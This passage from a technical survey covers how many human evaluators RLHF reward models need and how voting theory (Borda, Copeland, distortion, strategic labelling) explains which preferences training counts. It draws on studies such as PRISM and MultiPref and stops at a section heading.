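For random pools, theorists have worked out how large a sample has to be. Bhattacharyya and Dey (2015), in *Sample Complexity for Winner Prediction in Elections*, ask how many votes one has to sample to predict the winner of an election with probability at least 1 − δ. They describe the closeness of the election by ε, the smallest fraction of votes that would have to change to produce a different winner. For a 60–40 split, ε is 0.1. With two candidates, the necessary number of votes is proportional to

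(1/ε²) · log(1/δ)

The bound again doesn't depend on the number of voters in the whole election. *Query-efficient winner prediction in district-based elections* (2026) notes that the matching lower bound follows from standard facts in statistics if the margin isn't tiny compared with the electorate. Therefore, no other way of choosing whom to ask can improve on random sampling by more than a constant factor.

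An inequality that Bhattacharyya and Dey use in their proofs shows that a sample of n voters predicts the wrong winner with probability at most 2·exp(−2nε²), where ε is the majority's share minus one half. For a 60–40 question, 185 people are always enough to bring that probability below 5%, though the bound is loose and about 70 would do. For a 51–49 question, the same calculation gives more than 18,000. A wrong prediction may matter less in that case, because almost as many people prefer the other answer.

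A reward model has to deal with many questions at once, but the number of people needed grows slowly with the number of questions. Suppose there are 1,000 questions, all with margins of at least 60–40, and the developer wants a 95% chance of getting every one right. The inequality then requires 530 people, compared with 185 for a single question. All 530 have to judge all 1,000 questions, however, which takes 530,000 labels. The required sample also grows slowly with the number of candidate answers. Bhattacharyya and Dey show that for the Borda rule, which ranks several answers at a time, it has to grow with the logarithm of that number.

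In practice developers avoid asking everyone everything by letting the reward model generalise. Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, gives a bound for this situation. Qiu's data consist of person–issue pairs, each made by drawing an issue at random and recording a random person's preference on it. A system then has to choose one collective answer for every issue, including issues that nobody in the sample judged. It can only choose from a limited set of overall patterns, as a reward model can only express the preferences that its weights allow. The theorem guarantees that for every available pattern, the rate of agreement with the sample is within ε of the rate of agreement with the population, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of pairs is at least

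(c/ε²) · V · (log V + log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))

Here ε is the permitted error, no longer the margin of victory, and c is an unspecified constant. V is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which measures flexibility as the largest number of yes-or-no issues on which the available patterns include every possible combination of answers. If a reward model computes a weighted sum of 4,096 fixed features, V is at most 4,096. A more flexible model needs more data because it can fit random variation in the sample. When the bound holds, the pattern that agrees with the most labels performs, on the population, within 2ε of the best available pattern.

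Without a value for c, a developer can't use the formula to work out how many labels to buy. More seriously, the formula counts pairs and assumes they are independent. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee about the population when 50,000 labels come from 20 people rather than from 50,000 random people, even if the 20 are a random sample. It also assumes that issues are sampled in proportion to their importance, whereas the prompts behind InstructGPT came from OpenAI's customers. Bhattacharyya and Dey's bound likewise requires random access to all voters, so neither result gives any guarantee when the pool is skewed.

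### More people or more judgements per item

A developer with a fixed budget has to decide how to spend it. If labels were the only cost, the best plan would be to hire as many people as possible and ask each for a single label. But recruiting, screening and training an evaluator costs money before the first label arrives. Survey statisticians have a standard formula for this trade-off. If adding a person costs as much as c labels, the best number of labels per person is

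m = √(c(1 − ρ)/ρ)

If adding a person costs as much as 100 labels, and ρ is 0.05 as before, the formula gives an optimum of 44 labels per person. A budget equal to the price of 50,000 labels then pays for about 350 people, who provide about 15,000 labels, equivalent to about 4,850 independent ones. Spending the same budget on 20 people yields 48,000 labels, equivalent to only about 400 independent ones. The larger group provides less than a third as many labels but about twelve times as much information, at least about the population's average taste. The optimal number of labels per person rises if ρ is lower or if training each person takes longer.

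The developer also has to choose between labelling many pairs once and labelling fewer pairs several times. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) studied this choice for datasets that test AI systems. The researchers simulated one model whose ratings came from the same distribution as the human ratings and another with 30% of its ratings randomly altered. They then looked for the smallest number of human ratings needed to tell the two apart reliably.

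The best number of ratings per item depended on how Pandita and colleagues compared the models. One of their datasets contains social media comments that people rated for toxicity in batches of 20. When they compared models by how often each matched the most common rating, it was best to collect one rating per comment and cover more comments. When they compared the whole spread of ratings, for example by the average distance between two distributions, the best number was between 10 and 40 per comment. Earlier work had treated the ratings of different items as independent, even though the same people usually rate many items. When Pandita and colleagues took the batches into account, the number of ratings needed to compare models by the most common rating rose from 500 to 2,500.

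These results are about test data and may not carry over to training. A reward model can average over many pairs that differ in wording but raise the same issue, so repeated judgements of any one pair are less necessary. Collecting one label per pair is probably better if the developer only wants to fit the average preference, but it is a poor way to find out which pairs divide people.

Collecting several labels from each person can reveal how preferences differ across a population. Halpern and colleagues review theoretical results showing that when each person makes only one comparison, the dataset looks the same whether everyone is indifferent between two answers or half the population strongly prefers one and half strongly prefers the other. With two comparisons per person, and under some conditions on how preferences are structured, a developer can work out which types of people there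 are and how common each type is. This requires a record of which labels came from the same person.

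## Social choice theory: whose preferences the training rule counts

Even when a pool of evaluators is perfectly representative, their conflicting choices still have to be combined somehow. Social choice theory is the study of how a group can combine its members' preferences into a collective decision. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), it applies here because a system trained on the pooled labels of unrepresentative contractors follows "an implicit aggregation rule, not society's preferences".

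### Reward training as an election

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that developers should treat the collection and use of feedback as a social choice problem. In election terms, the developer decides who votes, what the ballot asks, how to combine the votes, and who is affected by the result. For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors voted by ranking a handful of answers, the Bradley–Terry loss combined their rankings, and the result affected OpenAI's customers and their users.

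The same votes can produce different winners depending on how they are combined. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options, in which each option wins under one of three rules. Four voters rank the options ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA. If each voter gives two points to their first choice and one to their second, C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. If the option with the fewest first places drops out and its supporters' next choices count instead, C is eliminated and A beats B by 12 votes to 11. Under ranked pairs, the method OpenAssistant used to merge its volunteers' rankings, B wins.

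No rule avoids every problem of this kind. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, only a dictatorship can meet three reasonable-sounding conditions: produce a consistent ranking whatever people prefer, respect unanimous preferences, and rank A against B using only people's preferences between A and B. Conitzer and colleagues note that voting theorists usually give up the last condition. The Bradley–Terry loss also violates this condition.

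*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) lists several ways in which reward training differs from an election. An election has a fixed list of candidates, while the possible prompts and answers are unlimited. Theorists usually assume that each voter ranks all the candidates, but each evaluator sees only a few pairs, and the evaluators may not be representative of the population. A reward model also has to score answers that nobody has voted on, whereas an election only has to produce a winner. Theorems about voting therefore apply exactly only in an idealised case, with one prompt, a fixed set of answers and complete knowledge of everyone's preferences. They are still useful because they show what the rule for combining preferences does when there is no sampling error.

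Reward training also differs from an election in that some evaluators get more votes than others. Siththaranjan and colleagues compare each label to a vote, so an evaluator who labels 3,000 pairs has a hundred times the voting weight of one who labels 30. Roughly 20 workers supplied about 80% of Anthropic's early data, so each of them had about 4% of the vote on average.

### Why Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by Borda score

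An answer's Borda score is the probability that a random evaluator prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. It is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, an eighteenth-century advocate of the points system that elected C in the example above. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with unlimited labels and a model that can give each answer any score, Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by their Borda scores. Halpern and colleagues trace the key equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results.

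The proof is short. Take one answer, y, and consider what happens to the loss if its score rises slightly while the other scores stay fixed. The change depends on the difference between two win rates: the rate at which the model predicts that y will beat a random alternative, and the rate at which it really does, which is its Borda score. If the predicted rate is too low, raising the score reduces the loss. If it is too high, lowering the score does. At the minimum the two rates must be equal for every answer:

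Average over y′ of 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y′)))) = Borda(y)

The left side always increases with r(y), so one answer gets a higher reward than another exactly when its Borda score is higher. The model has to match each answer's average win rate, but not the result of any particular head-to-head contest.

Suppose that a prompt has three possible answers. Most of the pool ranks them A, B, C, and a minority of share s ranks them B, C, A. Answer A wins a share 1 − s of its comparisons with either alternative, so its Borda score is 1 − s. B wins a share s of its comparisons with A and all its comparisons with C, which gives (1 + s)/2. C gets s/2. B therefore scores higher than A when

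(1 + s)/2 > 1 − s, or s > 1/3

When the minority is 45% of evaluators, most still prefer A to B, but the fitted model scores B 0.53 points higher, as if 63% of them preferred B. B scores higher because it beats C every time, whereas A loses to C in 45% of comparisons.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a five-person version. Three people rank the colours blue, red, green, and two rank them red, green, blue. Under Borda count, red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2, so red wins although three of the five people rank blue first. *Jackpot!* treats this result as counterintuitive, but it can be defended. In the 45% example, B is everyone's first or second choice, while A is the last choice of nearly half the pool. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broad acceptability, and note the classic criticism that it rewards bland options. Dai and Fleisig cite the political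 theorist David Miller, who argued that Borda often works well but that key moral decisions might call for majority rule.

### Majority labels and the Copeland rule

Many developers keep only the majority label for each pair. Halpern and colleagues point out that this changes the voting rule to Copeland's rule, which ranks options by the number of head-to-head contests they win. The theorem above still applies, but to altered data in which every contest ends 100–0, so an answer's Borda score is the share of contests it wins. In the example, A wins both of its contests whenever s is below one half.

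| Share of pool ranking B, C, A | Borda scores of A, B and C | Winner, individual labels | Winner, majority labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.45, 0.78, 0.28 | B | B |
| 45% | 0.55, 0.73, 0.23 | B | A |
| 20% | 0.80, 0.60, 0.10 | A | A |

Suppose the minority makes up 45% of the target population but only 20% of the pool. With individual labels, the skew changes the winner from B to A. If the developer trains a language model on the scores at β = 3, starting from a base model that gives the three answers equally often, the trained model will give answer B about 11% of the time instead of 82%. With majority labels, the skew has no effect, because the skewed pool and a representative pool produce the same training data.

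Majority labels are not safer in general. They were unaffected in the first case only because the losing side has no effect on them, whether it is 20% or 45% of the pool. If people who rank B first make up 55% of the population but 45% of the pool, the winner changes from B to A under majority labels, while B wins both times under individual labels. Each rule has its own threshold, so predicting the effect of a skewed pool requires knowing the rule as well as the size of the skew.

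These shares are of labels rather than people. Suppose the pool exactly matches the population, with a 45% minority, but each majority member gives a little over three times as many labels as each minority member. The minority then supplies 20% of the labels, and A wins.

The 50% threshold for majority labels also assumes that the whole pool judges every pair. If three randomly chosen evaluators judge each pair, the 45% minority will outvote the majority on about 43% of the A–B pairs. A model trained on many similar pairs will then receive labels split in nearly the original proportions. By the same arithmetic as before, B now wins whenever the minority exceeds about 39% of the pool. With one evaluator per pair, the majority label is that person's label. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that RLHF does respect pairwise majorities when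 a single evaluator labels each comparison. This result is less reassuring if the "majority" for each pair is one person, who may well disagree with most of the population.

### How the choice of alternatives changes the winner

No evaluator ranks C first, but including it affects which answer wins. When A and B are the only answers, B needs the support of more than half of the pool. Adding C lowers that threshold to a third. If the developer also adds a paraphrase of C, which everyone ranks just below the original, the threshold drops to a quarter, because everyone now ranks two answers below B. Under majority labels, A would still win as long as most of the pool preferred it to B.

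Halpern and colleagues report a proof that standard Bradley–Terry training is sensitive to near-duplicate answers. Language models often produce many versions of the same answer, so near-duplicates could easily affect the reward model by accident. They also present a modified loss that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, though the developer must decide which answers count as close.

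Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove a version of the Borda theorem for DPO and show how sensitive the results can be to the mix of sampled answers. In one example, two equally large groups disagree about two answers, and a third answer is neither group's favourite. Raising the third answer's share of the sample from 2% to 4% changes which of the other two wins. Collecting more labels would not remove this sensitivity, because the example already assumes unlimited data.

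Shirali and colleagues also tried this on a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They treated the possible replies as competing answers and estimated how much Republicans, Democrats and everyone else valued each one. The Borda score ranked "not too likely" first, although it was only the second or third preference of each group. "Not at all likely" had the highest average value. A moderate change in how often each reply appeared as an alternative changed the Borda winner. The values are estimates from a model of how people choose, so this is a demonstration on realistic numbers, not a measurement of anyone's welfare.

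The Borda theorem assumes that training can set each answer's score independently. A real reward model uses the same weights to score every answer, and *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) reports that a model whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features cannot implement the Borda rule. Such a model can even violate unanimity. Suppose its only feature is the length of an answer. Evaluators prefer the longer answer in most pairs, but in one pair they all prefer the shorter one because the longer one contains an error. The model learns to score longer answers higher, so it ranks this pair against every evaluator's preference. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that unanimity violations can happen under a wide range of loss functions, even when the training data include everyone's preference on every pair. These failures would be easy to mistake for the effect of a small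 or unrepresentative pool.

### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" for anything that influences a label without being an input to the model. This includes the evaluator's identity and family income, but also a passing mistake, the day of the week, or the instructions the evaluator was following. The Borda theorem covers all of these because it depends only on how often evaluators choose one answer over another, not on why.

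Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to the value of every answer, training still ranks answers by their average value, given enough labels. Ordinary carelessness may add roughly this kind of variation. Problems arise when a hidden factor matters much more for some answers than for others, as family income does for an answer about the Pell Grant.

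Researchers tested the effect of hidden instructions using the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of Anthropic's early dataset, which developers often merge. They trained one reward model on each part and one on both, then used the models to score pairs of replies to "jailbreak" prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. The helpfulness model scored the harmful reply above the safe one on 52.4% of prompts, the harmlessness model on 3.7%, and the combined model on 25.1%. The combined model correctly predicted 68.2% of evaluators' choices about helpfulness, slightly below the helpfulness model's 72.6%.

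These results show that labels can conflict even if the evaluators have identical values, so a developer who finds disagreement in a dataset can't assume that it comes from the mix of evaluators. They don't show that the Borda rule in particular caused the problem, because any single score would have to compromise between two such different instructions.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also developed a way to detect hidden context when nobody has recorded it. Their reward model gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single number. They then calculate the share of the total variation in scores that comes from differences between answers. In one version of the method, this share was 89% for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. The method can show that context is missing from the data but can't identify it.

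### Labels do not record strength of preference

Suppose the admissions company has fixed its pool so that 40% of its evaluators come from low-income families, the same share as among all applicants. If every student votes by income, 60% of labels still favour the essay answer, which ends up 0.41 points ahead. Whether this is the right result depends on how much the students care. If a low-income student gains ten points from the grant answer and a richer one loses one point in wasted time, its average benefit is 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4 points. If the low-income student gains only one point, the labels are the same, but the average benefit is −0.2 points and the essay answer is better.

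Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that learns only from comparisons, without the hidden context, can always rank answers by average benefit. Their analysis also shows that the Borda score tends to underweight strong preferences, because it replaces the value a person puts on an answer with the answer's rank among the alternatives. An answer that someone desperately needs therefore counts for little more than one they mildly prefer to everything else. They point out that this could also be an advantage, because a rule that gave full weight to extreme preferences might let a small group of fanatics decide.

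Pooled labels lose most of the information about how much people care. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that people with weaker preferences choose less consistently, so their inconsistency should reflect the strength of their preferences. But if someone values one answer four points above another, the model predicts that they will pick it 98.2% of the time. Doubling the gap to eight points raises this to 99.97%, which hardly changes the labels.

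For example, suppose a quarter of the population prefers the first of two answers by four points and the rest prefer the second by two-thirds of a point. The model predicts that the labels will split almost exactly 50–50, as they would if everyone were indifferent, even though the first answer is better by about half a point on average.

### Distortion

How bad can the result be? Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, answer this with a measure called distortion:

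Distortion = worst case of (best achievable average benefit ÷ average benefit delivered)

Distortion measures a method's worst-case loss across all possible populations, where each person values each answer between 0 and 1. A distortion of 2 means that for some population, the method achieves only half the average benefit it could have. The calculation assumes an unlimited random sample of users, so none of the loss comes from a small or skewed pool.

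The bounds depend on how sharply people choose, which Halpern and colleagues write as η. (Gölz and colleagues call it β, but it has nothing to do with the strength of training.) At η = 5, someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time, and someone who sees a difference of only 0.1 picks it 62% of the time. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person makes just one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

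(η/2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

At η = 5 the bound is about 2.5, so for some population even the best method will deliver no more than 40% of the achievable average. The bound increases with η, so it is lower when choosers are noisier. Their pooled labels contain more information about the strength of their preferences, because the chance that they pick an answer varies almost in proportion to how much they prefer it.

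Gölz and colleagues find that if training can move the model any distance from the base model, the distortion of RLHF is at least about η for large η, and at most proportional to η². Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a model to win at least half of its head-to-head comparisons against any rival model, achieves about η/2, the best possible. When training has to keep the model close to the base model, as it does in practice, Nash learning keeps its guarantee, but the distortion of RLHF and DPO can grow exponentially with η. If the two answers in each pair are not drawn independently, the distortion of RLHF and DPO has no upper limit.

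Oko, Ulichney and colleagues published a more favourable analysis, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, in 2026. (Nika Haghtalab is an author of both papers.) They studied a form of RLHF that caps extreme rewards, and traced the exponential loss to a mismatch between the answers evaluators compare and the answers the base model tends to give. In a representative range of training strengths, the distortion is roughly proportional to η · B, where B is an upper bound on the mismatch, measured on a logarithmic scale. If the base model gives some answer 20 times as often as it appears in the comparisons, B must be at least 3. When there is no mismatch, RLHF is within a constant factor of the best possible method. They conclude that RLHF does not usually break down simply because users disagree.

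The two results are compatible, and together they give developers a practical reason to collect comparisons of their own model's answers. A developer who trains a new model on an old public dataset could easily have a large mismatch. But when Oko and colleagues call RLHF "decent" in their title, they mean relative to a bound that already allows large losses. Both papers study the worst case, which may be far from typical. Average benefit can also be high while one group does badly, so *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) looks for guarantees that hold for groups.

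### What a second comparison reveals

Asking each person about the same issue twice, rather than once, makes it possible to distinguish an indifferent population from one split evenly between two firm, opposing preferences. A person's two choices match half the time in the indifferent population and always match in the divided one.

More generally, let p be the probability that a given person picks the first answer. A single label from each person reveals only the average of p across the population. If people decide afresh each time, the share who pick the first answer twice is the average of p², and

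Average of p² = (average of p)² + variance of p

Suppose that each person labels the same pair of answers twice, and 60% of all labels favour the essay answer. If 36% of people choose it both times, everyone has the same 60% tendency and the disagreement is noise. If 60% choose it both times, the population consists of one group that always chooses the essay answer and another that never does. A figure between 36% and 60% indicates a mixture of noise and stable differences between people.

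Shirali and colleagues improve DPO by using pairs of labels from the same person. When people differ, the pooled win rate is closer to 50% than the average strength of preference would imply, and the gap grows with the variance between people. They use the pairs to estimate this variance and approximately correct for it, which requires knowing only which labels came from the same person. Halpern and colleagues review results in which two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences. In those cases, a developer could choose a goal other than the highest average, such as favouring answers that benefit everyone a little over answers that divide people.

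Gölz and colleagues show that collecting two or more comparisons from each person does not remove the lower bound of about η/2 for RLHF and Nash learning, because both methods pool the labels and ignore who gave them. Consistent choices also indicate a strong preference only to the extent that the Bradley–Terry assumption holds. Someone might pick a gold necklace over a silver one every time without caring much about jewellery.

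### Strategic evaluators

So far everyone has voted honestly, but under the Borda rule a person can sometimes gain by lying, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. Suppose 13 members of a 20-person pool rank the answers A, B, C and the other seven rank them B, C, A. B wins with a Borda score of 0.675 to A's 0.65. If one of the 13 falsely ranks B last, B loses some of its comparisons with C and its score falls to 0.65, tying with A. If two of them do it, A wins. In a pool of 1,000 with the same proportions, it would take 51 people to make A win.

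About 5% of the votes need to be dishonest in both cases, but two people can agree on a plan much more easily than 51 can. The outcome also depends on the share of labels rather than the share of people, so an evaluator who gives 4% of all labels, like the average member of Anthropic's group of 20, could eliminate most of B's lead alone.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a single evaluator can reduce the average benefit almost to zero. In their example, this evaluator strongly disagrees with all the others and pretends to care a great deal about a feature of the answers that matters to nobody. The proof concerns a method designed for evaluators with different preferences, not ordinary pooled training. In ordinary training, each label has a limited effect on the scores, and an evaluator can exaggerate only by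 choosing the same way every time. The danger is greater on topics that only one or two evaluators have labelled, because there are few other labels to outweigh theirs.

Developers could use a strategyproof rule, under which nobody can gain by lying. But Kleine Buening and colleagues show that with k evaluators, any such rule delivers at most 1/k of the best achievable average benefit in the worst case, or 5% for a pool of 20. They rely on a classic theorem in voting theory, which states that a strategyproof rule must either always follow one particular voter or only ever choose between two fixed options.

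They therefore propose a compromise that estimates each evaluator's preferences separately and takes the median. Under additional assumptions, evaluators then gain little by lying. The bound on its error includes a term proportional to √(d/k), where d is the number of features and k is the number of evaluators, so the guarantee is weak for a pool of 40 people if the reward model has thousands of features. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) analyses two simpler rules that are strategyproof in its setting. One takes a separate vote on each question that the system will face, and the other picks an evaluator at random and uses that person's preferences for every question. Both assume that the developer already knows each evaluator's reported preferences, which a pooled dataset does not contain.

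Dai and Fleisig are less worried about strategic voting. To manipulate a reward model, an evaluator has to influence scores for a practically endless range of answers, most of which they will never see. Dai and Fleisig cite research on simpler yes-or-no classifiers in which about 10% of evaluators had to coordinate to change the results substantially. They think poor incentives, incomplete instructions and ordinary cognitive biases may be more common problems than deliberate manipulation. That seems right for contractors who want to finish their work and keep their jobs. Ten percent would be over a thousand volunteers for OpenAssistant but four contractors for InstructGPT, so the figure is more reassuring for OpenAssistant.

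## Different pools judging the same models and answers

The calculations so far used assumed preferences. Several research teams have measured how much real pools disagree by having different pools judge the same AI models or answers. None of these teams trained a reward model on each pool's labels, so their findings apply only to the labels a reward model would be trained on.

### PRISM

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* is the most detailed study of this kind, and auditors of finished reward models have since used it as a yardstick. In late 2023, the study recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. It selected its UK and US samples to match the census on age, ethnicity and gender, and balanced the remaining participants across other regions.

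The researchers asked each participant to have two conversations about anything, two about their values, and two about something controversial where they live. Up to four randomly chosen models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software converted the slider's position to a score from 1 to 100 but did not display it. The researchers told the models to answer in about 50 words, partly so that participants would not rate answers higher just for being long.

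PRISM uses 21 models chosen in October 2023, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. Newer models replaced these long ago, so PRISM is unsuitable for choosing a chatbot today, but it is still useful for seeing how much a ranking depends on who is asked.

In PRISM, a model's rank depended quite heavily on who was judging. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than among all participants. The smallest Llama 2 model fell seven places in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven in Africa. The subject of the conversation mattered too. Zephyr 7B, a small open model, did well on controversial subjects but not in the open-ended conversations, while Claude 2 did the reverse. The researchers also applied their ranking method to votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where volunteers compare models. OpenAI's GPT models did much better there than in PRISM, and Zephyr did worse. But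 Chatbot Arena's users also ask for more help with coding and other tasks, so the difference can't be attributed to the people alone.

Some of this movement is due to chance, because a ranking from few people is unstable. The researchers measured the instability by drawing random groups from 1,246 participants. In a group of ten, about six people had scored each model, any two models had been compared about once, and almost any model could rank near the top. In a group of 100, about 63 people had scored each model and any two models had been compared about 14 times, but the top ten were still hard to separate. InstructGPT's pool had fewer than 50 people, although each gave far more labels.

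### Choosing one model for everyone

PRISM's sampling experiment tests what happens when a few people pick a model that everybody then has to use. The researchers repeatedly drew random groups of 10, 20, 50 or 100 from the representative US sample, as well as groups of 100 that contained only men, only white people or only people aged 45 and over. Each group picked the model its members had rated highest on average. The researchers then looked up how the whole US sample, non-male participants, non-white participants and people under 45 had rated that model.

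Smaller groups more often picked a model that the full US sample rated worse. When everyone in a group came from one demographic, the group's choices tended to be worse for people outside that demographic. For instance, all-male groups of 100 made worse choices for the full sample than mixed groups of the same size.

All-white groups appeared to do better than mixed groups for the US sample as a whole, but worse for non-white participants. An example with invented numbers shows how a skewed pool can serve the whole population better than a representative one.

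Suppose that 70% of people belong to a majority that gives model X an average rating of 70 and model Y a rating of 64. The minority gives X 55 and Y 66. X has the higher overall average, but only by 65.5 to 64.6. If the typical sampling error in this gap is 3.5 points, a mixed group of 100 evaluators will pick X about 60% of the time. A group from the majority alone will pick X about 96% of the time, because its expected gap is six points. Switching from the mixed group to the majority-only group lowers the minority's average rating of the chosen model from 59.4 to 55.5. It also raises the whole population's average very slightly, so a developer who checked only that average would prefer the majority-only group.

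No single model could have suited most people. The most popular model in the US sample got the top rating in 45% of the opening rounds in which it appeared. Most rounds had four models, so a model with no advantage would win about 25% of the time. The winner's share could only be lower if participants compared it with all 20 other models at once, instead of usually just three chosen at random.

The UK sample gave similar results, as did a second analysis that counted top ratings instead of averaging scores. The samples were too small to guarantee that they represented their countries in ways the researchers had not measured. The groups may also have differed in what they talked about. If men ask more questions on subjects where a certain model is strong, an all-male group will pick that model even if women would judge the same answers in the same way. The researchers acknowledge that their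 experiment can't separate this explanation from a real difference in taste. (Subject matter doesn't explain everything, however. Eight participants who opened with "hello" got the same reply word for word, and their scores ranged from 21 to 100.)

Another problem is that the researchers tested each choice on the same people from whom they drew the groups. A mixed group includes some of the non-white participants whose ratings count towards the outcome, while an all-white group includes none. This probably exaggerates the harm to outsiders somewhat.

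PRISM describes a better experiment, which would train language models on feedback from different groups and then measure how well each model served everyone else. That was beyond the project's scope, so PRISM approximates it by having people choose among finished models.

### Age, ethnicity and politics

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), a much larger study, has since found the same kind of dependence with newer models. The researchers recruited 23,404 people in the US and the UK by age, ethnicity and political affiliation to compare 28 models two at a time. Each participant chose a topic, wrote to both models at once for at least three turns, then named a winner or declared a tie. The study collected roughly 2,000 comparisons from each of 22 groups.

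Age made the most difference. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK it fell from second to tenth. This is some reason to worry about pools with few older people, such as Anthropic's early one.

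Changes in rank can make a difference in taste look larger than it is. Many of the lower-ranked models in this study were statistically indistinguishable, so a tiny change in score can move a model several places. The age groups agreed more about the top of the list, where Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall and among the older groups in both countries. As in PRISM, participants chose their own topics, so younger and older people may have tested the models on different things. All three researchers work for Prolific, which recruited the participants and has a commercial interest in showing that careful recruitment matters.

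### Experts and crowdworkers on the same answers

If everyone judges the same answers, topics can't explain the disagreement. In MultiPref, one of the two datasets that Zhang and colleagues searched for divided preferences, two ordinary crowdworkers and two experts with a graduate degree in the relevant field judged each pair of answers. The dataset contains 10,461 pairs from six models, and *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) reports 227 evaluators.

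MultiPref assumed that people within each of its two pools did not vary. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) tested this assumption and found that the two experts who judged a pair disagreed 50.1% of the time. With only two judges from each pool per pair, it is hard to say what the experts prefer when they split. Jha therefore concentrated on the 2,885 pairs (28%) on which the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers.

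Even on these pairs, the pools gave different verdicts 23.6% of the time, counting cases in which only one pool called a tie. They named opposite winners on 9.2%, or about 265 pairs. Jha found a similar rate in MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots. The benchmark's creators and recruited experts named opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 items where each group agreed internally.

Jha calls 9.2% a floor because unanimous pairs are probably easier. But the rate for the whole dataset depends on how splits within a pool are settled. If every split counts as a tie, the pools name opposite winners on 2.5% of all pairs. These are the same 265 or so pairs, divided by 10,461 instead of 2,885. Three other rules for settling splits give 9.4%, 16.8% and 29.8%. The rule for combining two people's labels can therefore change the apparent disagreement between experts and crowdworkers more than tenfold,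 even when the judgements are the same.

In a small earlier comparison, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024, *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*) found a similar pattern. They had two groups judge 209 pairs of answers. One group was highly educated in-house staff with several rounds of training, whom they call experts, and the other was people hired from the general public. The groups agreed on 70% of pairs and gave opposite verdicts on 4.5%, or about nine pairs. Counting only verdicts that named a winner, these figures rose to 77% and 6.5%. They don't add up to 100%, presumably because a pair still counted if just one group named a winner. Nine pairs are too few for a reliable estimate, and the experts in this study had company training, while MultiPref's had academic degrees.

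### How much of the 9.2% is noise?

Two people from the same pool can disagree with another two from that pool, so some of the 265 reversals would have happened even if experts and crowdworkers had identical tastes. A simple model gives an idea of how many. Suppose that there are no ties, and that on every pair each person, expert or not, picks the more popular answer with probability 0.82. Two people will both pick it with probability 0.82², or 0.672, and will both pick the other answer with probability 0.18², or 0.032. If both pools are unanimous, the chance that they name opposite winners is

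2 × 0.672 × 0.032 / (0.672 + 0.032)² ≈ 9%

This is almost as large as the observed figure, even though the model assumes no difference between the pools. In the model, two people from the same pool disagree on about 30% of pairs. MultiPref's experts disagreed on 50%. Some of those disagreements probably involved ties, but disagreement within a pool could easily be large enough to produce 9.2%.

MultiPref's data could settle whether the two pools differ. Two experts and two crowdworkers judged each pair of answers. When they split two against two, there are three possible ways to divide them, and only one puts both experts on the same side. If experts and crowdworkers were interchangeable, the experts would oppose the crowdworkers in about a third of these splits, and each pool would be divided in the rest. Given the 265 reversals, in which the experts opposed the crowdworkers, there should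 then be about 530 pairs on which each pool was divided. A much lower number would be good evidence that the pools differ, but Jha does not report how many there were.

Other results in the paper suggest that crowdworkers and experts favoured somewhat different models. Switching from expert to crowd labels changed the six models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Each model appears in about 3,500 comparisons on average, so independent random errors would typically change a win rate by about one point. A few busy evaluators with unusual tastes could also have caused the excess.

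AI judges' agreement rates also suggest that the pools differ. Jha had three open-weight language models judge 2,500 of the pairs, and all three agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 points. If the pools were interchangeable, the judges should have agreed with both about equally often. Jha first suspected that label noise explained the gap, but withdrew this explanation because the least noisy judges showed the smallest gaps.

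Yan and colleagues found the opposite with GPT-4, which agreed with their in-house experts on 64% of 85 pairs and with the general public on only 44%. They had chosen pairs on which the two groups disagreed, and their prompts included logic and mathematics, where training may help people spot the correct answer. Which pool an AI judge resembles probably depends on the judge and the questions. Developers who report how often an AI judge agrees with humans should also describe the people it was compared with.

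### Why the ranking of six models did not change

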